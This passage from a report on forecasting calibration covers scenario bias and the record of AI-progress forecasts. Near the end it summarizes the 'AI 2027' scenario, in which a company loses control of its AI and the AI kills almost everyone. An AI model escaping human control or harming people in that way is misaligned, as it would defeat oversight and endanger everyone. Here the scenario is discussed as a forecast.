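Overconfidence is most likely when forecasters pick one range out of many, look more than a year ahead and never have their probabilities scored. Underconfidence is most likely on short-range yes-or-no questions when forecasters know the subject and have to defend their answers. Only the evidence on training and teamwork comes from a randomized experiment. The rest comes from comparing different people who answered different questions, so we can't tell how much each condition contributes.

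### Does this apply to technology?

The best direct evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 percent. In 2026 Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues published an analysis of about a million questions from three such markets and the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from hours to years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the main result, that overall, events given a probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when little information was available.

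Technology was one of the exceptions. Blizovsky (2026), in the Israeli science magazine Hayadan, reports that the forecasts systematically overestimated the chance of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it in elections. A bias toward expecting things to happen is different from overconfidence. If a market gives an invention a 20 percent chance of arriving by a deadline and such inventions arrive 12 percent of the time, the market should have been more confident that it wouldn't arrive. Still, the stated probability that an invention will arrive is probably too high.

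Medical research provides a small example of the same bias. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* asked experts whether repeats of five laboratory studies would confirm the original results. None did, but only 20 percent of the experts' forecasts about statistical significance favored the correct outcome. These were yes-or-no questions in the experts' own field, so neither a simple format nor expertise guarantees good calibration. But there were only five studies, so the experts may have been unlucky in which ones they were asked about.

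Long-range technology forecasts also share most of the conditions that go with overconfidence. Someone who forecasts when an invention will arrive is choosing one range out of many, as the economists were. She may wait ten years for her first result, and her readers may never score her forecasts. She also has less evidence than an economist, who can look up how much growth has varied over the past fifty years. If Muehlhauser is right that Kahn and Wiener gave each of their 100 innovations a probability above 83 percent, their hit rate of 45 percent implies that they were overconfident by about 40 points, somewhat more than the economists' 30.

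Technology forecasters are probably overconfident too, but the economists' figures don't carry over to them, because nobody has a large set of long-range technology forecasts with stated probabilities from which to measure the gap. Lowering every 53 percent to 23 percent would be no better justified than copying the Canadian correction. Asking whether an invention will arrive by a given date, instead of in which year, should reduce overconfidence, since the forecaster has only two possible answers.

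Tournament questions are also easier in a way that scores don't reflect, because someone else has already chosen which events to ask about. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16 percent named the event that went on to move markets. Someone writing a technology scenario has to think of the right events before judging how likely they are.

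## Why do detailed scenarios come true less often than they seem likely to?

A scenario is a story about future events that follow from one another, and it comes true only if all of them happen. Adding an event can therefore only lower its probability. Yet readers, including professional forecasters, often find the longer story easier to believe. A writer who keeps choosing the most likely next event can also end up with a story that moves too fast.

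### Multiplying the steps

By the conjunction rule of probability, the chance that several events all happen is no higher than the chance of the least likely one. A scenario with nine near-certain steps and one 30 percent step therefore has at most a 30 percent chance of coming true.

A detailed scenario is usually less likely than any single step in it. If five steps are independent and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. With ten steps it is 11 percent.

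Steps in a real scenario are rarely independent. When they share a cause, each added step still lowers the scenario's probability, but by less. Suppose an investment boom has a 50 percent chance of happening, and each step has a 95 percent chance if it happens and a 65 percent chance if it doesn't. Each step's overall chance is still 80 percent.

| Steps | Independent | With the shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
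| 5 | 33% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 31% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |

This correction applies only if the 80 percent is each step's chance on its own. If it is each step's chance once the earlier steps have happened, it already accounts for the links between them, and the chance of all five steps is about 33 percent, with no correction needed. One step can also make another less likely, which makes the whole scenario less likely than it would be if the steps were independent.

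### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters follow the conjunction rule. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test on 245 Canadian students, with a question about a flood.

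| Final event | Alone | With a cause added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet break in relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| 30% fall in US oil use (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1%, after a California earthquake |

The figures are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating the average. The forecasters rated the invasion and the break together more than three times as likely as the break alone. Neither event happened in 1983.

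*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out that people couldn't have taken "a break in relations" to mean a break without an invasion, because each group saw only one statement. For the same reason, no individual forecaster contradicted herself. A kinder interpretation is that the first group hadn't thought of a Polish crisis, and the second group had been reminded of one. That would be a failure of imagination more than of logic, but it would still make a detailed scenario look likelier than its ending alone.

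Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland than to judge the chance of both. The first probability is much higher, and it seems to raise their estimate of the second. Adding a motive has a similar effect. When students read about a man under police investigation, 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the share rose to 50 percent, although he could have had many other motives.

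Detailed scenarios also make success seem more likely than it is, because a plan can fail in many ways and no single one sounds probable. If a plan needs 14 independent steps to go right and each has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, it is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how common the mistake is. How often people make it also depends heavily on the wording. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25 percent made the mistake, and the share fell to 11 percent when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman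 and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when questions use frequencies. Here the error became much less common but didn't disappear. A reader could apply the same method to a scenario by asking in how many of 100 futures the ending happens, and then in how many of those it happens the way the story describes.

### Storylines without probabilities

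Planners often write several detailed storylines to show a range of possible futures, without assigning them probabilities. The engineer Granger Morgan and his colleague David Keith argued in 2008 that this tends to narrow the range people imagine. Morgan summarizes the argument in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, saying that the more detail a storyline has, the more probable it seems and the harder it becomes to think of other ways of reaching the same outcome. He presents this as his own view, based on psychology experiments rather than tests on planners.

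Suppose there are six independent ways for electricity demand to end up high, each with a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one happens is 47 percent. A reader with a vivid story about one of them may overestimate the chance of that story and still underestimate the chance of high demand.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to the missing probabilities for another reason. He argued that analysts would have to work them out for themselves. He had urged the team writing a set of emissions scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to say how likely each one was. The team refused, explaining in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* that the future is inherently unpredictable, so a single "best guess" scenario was neither desirable nor possible.

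Forecasters can give a probability to a region, such as demand between two levels in 2050. Morgan grants that nobody can give one to an exact path, since any single line through a continuous range of futures has a probability of zero. Reviewing a draft of *Global-Change Scenarios*, a US government report, he also suggested that people had made little use of the IPCC's storylines because nobody could work out what to do with so much detail.

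Morgan and Keith propose bounding analysis as a remedy. The analyst picks one quantity and lists every development that could make it high and every one that could make it low, then has critics revise the lists repeatedly. For American electricity demand, electric cars and data centers might go on the high list, and better insulation and factory closures on the low list. This produces a range with many possible explanations for each end, instead of a few detailed scenarios. The lists can still miss developments nobody has thought of.

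In *Needed*, Morgan (2013) also suggests starting from the most important outcomes and working backward to what would have to happen first. When he and others tried to get contributors to a US climate assessment to do this, those with little analytical experience were uncomfortable.

Factors other than psychology also narrow scenarios. The Tyndall Centre's *Lessons from two decades of energy scenario development* (2026) describes a workshop whose themes included the influence of whoever commissions a scenario, a bias toward the status quo, and a habit of overestimating carbon capture while underestimating renewables. These are participants' impressions, though the last one fits the energy agencies' record.

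### Scenarios as rehearsals

Many scenario planners would say that these criticisms mistake a scenario for a forecast. In their view, a scenario lets managers rehearse a decision before they face it. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell (2005)* describes scenarios as coherent, credible stories about different futures and denies that they are predictions. According to Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, scenario planners trace their method to Herman Kahn, who refined it at RAND after the Second World War to help groups make decisions about an uncertain future.

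The oil company Shell is the best-known example of scenario planning. Wack, who ran the planning there, recounts in *Scenarios* (1985) that its first four scenarios, written in the early 1970s, gave top managers no basis for a decision. His team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking within about five years, and concluded that it would then prefer higher prices to higher output. Shell's managers were therefore ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Wack is describing his own department's success, and one company's preparation can't show how often the method works.

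Wack also distinguished uncertain events from those that had, in effect, already begun. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, one can forecast that it will flood downstream within days. Including such an event makes a scenario more detailed but barely lowers its probability. He thought the "surprise-free" scenario, in which events unfold as managers expect, rarely came true. He included it anyway, because managers would reject the whole set of scenarios if none reflected their own outlook.

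This defense works well for a set of contrasting stories, but less well for a single one. Kahn didn't always disclaim prediction. He and Wiener had called their 100 innovations very likely, and Kahn, Brown and Martel later wrote in *The First Task* that the virtue of their image of the future was that it might prove accurate, not that it might prove useful. The IPCC sensibly counts a projection as a forecast once someone calls it "most likely" (its definitions are reprinted in the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values*, 2013). By that definition, a detailed scenario set in a most likely year, as "AI 2027" was, is at least partly a forecast.

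Even a rehearsal needs rough probabilities, because a company can't prepare equally for everything.

### Choosing the likeliest step each time

A forecaster who builds a scenario by choosing the most likely next event at each step may not end up with the most likely scenario. Suppose a drug has a 60 percent chance of passing its trial. If it passes, there is a 40 percent chance that regulators approve it for everyone, a 30 percent chance that they approve it only for severe cases and a 30 percent chance that they ask for another trial. If it fails, there is a 95 percent chance that the company drops it. Choosing the most likely event at each step leads to a scenario in which the drug passes and is approved for everyone, which has a 24 percent chance. The most likely scenario is that the drug fails and the company drops it, which has a 38 percent chance.

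The most likely detailed scenario can also be very untypical. If each month has an independent 10 percent chance of a major surprise, such as a war or a market crash, the most likely sequence for the next five years has no surprises. Yet that sequence has only about a 1 in 550 chance of happening, and the average number of surprises is six.

Delays cause a further problem. Suppose a project has three consecutive stages of independent duration, and the probability density of each stage taking t years is t·exp(−t). This density has a long right tail, with a mode of 1 year, a median of about 1.7 and a mean of 2. The density for the whole project is then t⁵·exp(−t)/120, which peaks at five years, although the modal durations of the stages add up to three.

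| | One stage | Sum of the three stages' figures | Whole project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | 1.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Median | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 5.7 years |
| Mean | 2.0 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |

A writer who gives each of the project's three stages its most likely duration, one year, will have the project finish in three years. The project as a whole will most likely take five years, and the chance of finishing within three is only 8 percent. Adding the stages' median durations gives five years, which is still early, with a 39 percent chance of finishing by then. Only the mean durations add up to the matching figure for the whole project. The other two sums are too early because a stage can finish at most a year sooner than its most likely duration but can overrun by many years.

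Correlation between the stages raises the chance of finishing on time here too. If the three stages' durations were perfectly correlated, the most likely total would be three years, and the chance of finishing by then would be 26 percent. Real projects probably fall between independence and perfect correlation.

The error can also go the other way. In this example, the chance that an unfinished stage will finish in the next month is always below 8 percent, so a writer who goes month by month and always picks the likelier outcome would never let the first stage end. Scenario writers avoid this by asking how long a stage will take, or by deciding that some breakthroughs must come eventually and placing them where they seem to fit.

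### What it means for a scenario to come true

As with Kurzweil's compound predictions, a scenario's score depends on whether the scorer counts each claim separately or requires all of them to be right. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, on average 80 percent of the claims will be right, but the chance that all ten are right is 11 percent.

The overall direction is the easiest part of a scenario to get right, and a forecast deserves credit for it only if informed people could have expected something else. Shell's planners deserve that credit for forecasting that a long oversupply of oil would give way to a sellers' market. They did worse on dates, since all four of their first scenarios put the increase in the producing countries' revenue in 1975.

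Even if every event in a scenario happens, they may not happen in the predicted order. Three events can happen in six different orders and five in 120, so predicting the order of five correctly is impressive unless some had to come before others, as a drug's trial must come before its approval.

Dates in a scenario depend on each other. If the first stage of the three-year project takes three years instead of one, and the other two take a year each as forecast, all three stages will finish two years late, although the writer misjudged only one duration. Scoring the durations as well as the dates shows whether she misjudged one duration or all three.

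The details of a scenario are the part least likely to come true, but its outcome can still happen in a way the scenario didn't describe. How much wrong details matter depends on the reader. An oil company deciding whether to build another refinery mainly needed to know that the market would turn, while a trader also needed to know the year.

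## How have past forecasts of AI progress fared?

Forecasters have misjudged AI in both directions. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading researchers expected machines to match people within a generation and were decades too early. Since 2021, when researchers began to score forecasts of AI progress systematically, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI models would do on benchmarks. Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have a more mixed record.

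### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. He and Allen Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, after 39 years.

People remember these misses because they are striking, so they are a poor sample. In a 2012 review, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third placed it about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'.

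A forecast date that keeps moving back is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose a forecaster in 1965 thinks human-level AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. She would give it even odds of arriving within 20 years, and she could honestly say the same in 1985 and 2005. Her view implies a 20 percent chance that it would still not have arrived by 2012. Simon's claim can't be defended this way because he gave a deadline without a probability.

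### Benchmark contests

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to check because they have a number and a date. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each forecasting question. The two best known were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which tests knowledge of school and professional subjects.

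When the forecasts were made, the best model solved about 7 percent of the problems in the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by mid-2022 and 52 percent by mid-2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast surprisingly bold, but a Google model came close to it almost three years early, scoring 50.3 percent in mid-2022. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) says that progress was much faster than predicted. Models also beat the forecasts on MMLU and a video recognition test, but fell short on the fourth benchmark, which measured how well image recognition systems resist pictures altered to fool them.

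The contest website may have caused some of the overconfidence. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the first results, one forecaster pointed out that the site limited how wide a forecast could be. He thought a wider range might have included the MMLU result, but was 90 percent sure the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for mid-2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two results are too few to establish that he is well calibrated, but they show no sign of the previous year's error.

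A larger contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, also with cash prizes, asked about much more than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy examined the 69 of the contest's 111 questions that had been settled and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark questions would have concluded that forecasters were too cautious about AI in general.

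### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

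Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
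| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters in the same tournament were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

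Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The tournament also showed no relationship between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so knowing who forecast benchmarks well is little help in deciding whose views about the end of the century to believe.

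### What people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the answers of 421 people. Many had worked in AI for five years or less. The group was unusually optimistic about the speed of progress, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

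| Question | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
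| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than those of 2021. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47. Based on some respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks forecasters failed to extend the existing trend and expected AI companies to avoid publicizing high hacking scores. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

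The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, partly because it started from an outdated number. AI Digest had told respondents that the companies' combined revenue rate was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure was from August 2024. The true combined rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. By this estimate, the outdated figure explains about 40 percent of the miss. The rest is because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, faster than the forecast implied.

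The respondents also gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise the danger rating it gave its own models for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If the three had been independent, these forecasts would have implied about a 12 percent chance of that. AI Digest has since run a similar survey for 2026, but the year is not over.

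### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a fixed group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, known as LEAP, which aims to map what computer scientists, economists and others believe about AI, and why. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI progress has already exceeded several of them.

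In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss amounted to only a few problems, however. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three among them, but none had solved more than one.

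The panel made a similar error with a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase the experts had expected over eight months had already appeared (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

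Benjamin Todd, a panel member, reports similar misses on other panel questions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He was more optimistic than most, forecasting a FrontierMath score of 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score reached 94 percent in September 2026. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI progress fits his 2025 argument that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, but he also scored his own forecasts and found them too low.

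These early results exaggerate how one-sided the panel's errors are. A forecast for 2030 that is too low is clearly wrong as soon as AI passes the forecast level, but one that is too high can't be confirmed wrong until 2030. Even if half of a panel's forecasts were too low and half too high, every forecast that had clearly failed halfway to the deadline would be one of the low ones.

The panel also asked people to rate how important AI will be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share whose modal forecast was "technology of the century", the level of electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent. The typical superforecaster moved from "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, to "technology of the century". But experts on average gave that level only a 35 percent chance, and they gave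 the two higher levels combined the same chance.

### Famous mathematics problems

The largest recorded miss concerns mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. According to Todd, the survey's median forecast was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of that kind in about 2054.

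Other groups expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem sooner, but still well after 2026. The expert panel's second survey, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), asked about AI solving a Millennium problem or substantially helping to solve one. The experts put the chance of this by 2030 at 20 percent, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Metaculus users forecast related events in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) and isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020).

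| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | Median 2054 |
| Panel experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users, November 2025 | Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | Median September 2031 |
| Metaculus users, June 2026 | AI solves one alone and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |

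On August 28, 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Within 88 hours, the agents had proved that the equations sometimes do, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The researchers surveyed in 2024 had expected this to take about 29 years, but it took less than two.

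These forecasts look worse when judged by their medians than by their full probability distributions. In June 2026 the Metaculus users' median date for an AI working alone was December 2035, but they also gave a 26.5 percent chance that it would happen before 2030, so the proof should not have been a great surprise. Their question is still open because it requires publication in a journal. However, only 17 people had answered it, and the median had moved six months later since November 2025, slightly the wrong way just before the proof.

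Todd had given a 7 percent chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. So the mathematics forecasts were wrong because people misjudged both a trend and what a high benchmark score would mean.

### When will AI match people?

AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption.

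| Survey year | Respondents | Even odds by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The first report on the 2022 results, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave a median of 2059. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Nobody can score these medians yet, but the change suggests that the researchers had not anticipated that year's progress.

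The wording of the question affected researchers' forecasts more than the year's news did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 their median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. Their median date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

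The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgment calls. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, identifies two more problems: selection bias, because people who respond may differ from those who don't, and anchoring, because any date in a question can influence the answer.

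Surveys of other groups do not show a steady move toward earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median of about 2040 to 2050 for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, which is earlier than the 2016 and 2022 surveys of researchers and close to the 2023 one. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If AGI does exist before 2100, the median date is 2050. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

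These dates are median answers to surveys that define human-level AI differently, so a change from one survey to another may reflect who answered or how the question was worded. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as the institute does, can separate changes of mind from changes in who answered.

### Revenue, jobs and self-driving cars

Adoption forecasts concern what people and companies do with AI, rather than what the best model can do. The central forecasts of AI revenue were too low, although people often expect adoption forecasts to be too high. Superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Todd's forecast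 of $225 billion in revenue for all the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have been about right so far. Todd says that most forecasters predicted no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and that none has appeared. This is weak evidence of skill, because someone who always predicts that a large economy will continue much as before will usually be right but will miss any large change.

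Self-driving cars are the best-known example of a technology that arrived later than forecast. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year, and started a small service in 2025. But Musk was promoting his own product, so his forecast is weak evidence of how independent forecasters did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares self-driving technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with new regulations in each city where they deploy it.

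Company leaders were also too optimistic about AI in general, but not by much. Todd thinks someone would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. He bases this on his impression of many public statements, which he did not collect systematically.

Forecasts of AI's social effects did worse than those of its abilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast through 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of the forecast's technical claims held up. Kokotajlo described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI assistants, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and that the internet would split into separate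 ideological zones. The internet did not split, and Kokotajlo has said that propaganda increased, but by less than he had feared.

Nardo argues that forecasters did well on technology because they could extend straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and that politics and culture have no such lines. In the survey for 2025, forecasters overestimated public concern about technology threefold, which fits this explanation. They also missed revenue by half even though it has a clear growth trend, which fits less well.

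### Is there a consistent bias?

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities much more often than they have overestimated them. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because the studies share questions. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and the survey for 2025 and the expert panel both used FrontierMath. Scores on all these tests also rose for the same reason: general-purpose language models improved quickly.

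Suppose a forecaster gives each of four results a 10 percent chance, and all four happen. If the results are independent, her odds imply a one in 10,000 chance of this, so they were almost certainly wrong. If all four depend on one development, the chance is one in ten, which could easily be bad luck. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament fall somewhere between these cases.

The choice of questions may also have contributed. Researchers design benchmarks that current models fail, and people write forecasting questions about the benchmarks where progress seems interesting. Scores on such tests can rise much further than they can fall. The one test where progress fell short of forecasts, Steinhardt's image test, was already several years old.

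Some causes of the errors can be corrected. One is an outdated starting point, as with the revenue figure and METR's task lengths. In population forecasting, too, errors in the starting figures caused most of the bias at short horizons. AI companies test models before releasing them, so public scores are always somewhat out of date, and forecasts that start from the latest one will tend to be too low. Another cause is that people think in percentage points. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

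A third cause was that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one, which was sensible at the time, but the faster rate lasted. If it had faded, the same method would have produced forecasts that were too high.

Forecasters also learn from their misses, so it is hard to know how much to correct their forecasts. Raising all seven median forecasts in the survey for 2025 by a fifth, to allow for past underestimates, would have brought those for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue closer to the outcome. It would have moved those for RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierMath and public concern further away, and put the SWE-Bench Verified forecast above 100 percent.

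## What did the "AI 2027" authors mean by their most likely year, and how has it held up?

"AI 2027" describes AI systems taking over AI research and far surpassing people within a single year. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but gave at least even odds that it would come later. AI progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted, and they pushed their dates back by several years. In November 2026 they moved the dates earlier again, close to those in the scenario.

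### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain then trains a model with about 200 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and uses its AIs to speed up its research while racing a Chinese rival. During 2027 the AIs go from doing all the company's coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and loses control of its AI, which kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds AI that people can control.

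"AI 2027" presents its scenario as a best guess and aims for predictive accuracy. The authors wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Writing period by period may have made the story move too fast.

They knew that many of the details were unlikely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the goals that the AIs develop in the story. He thought any specific guess about an AI's goals would be improbable.

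### The most likely year and the medians

In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were later. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40 percent. Lifland's median was 2031.

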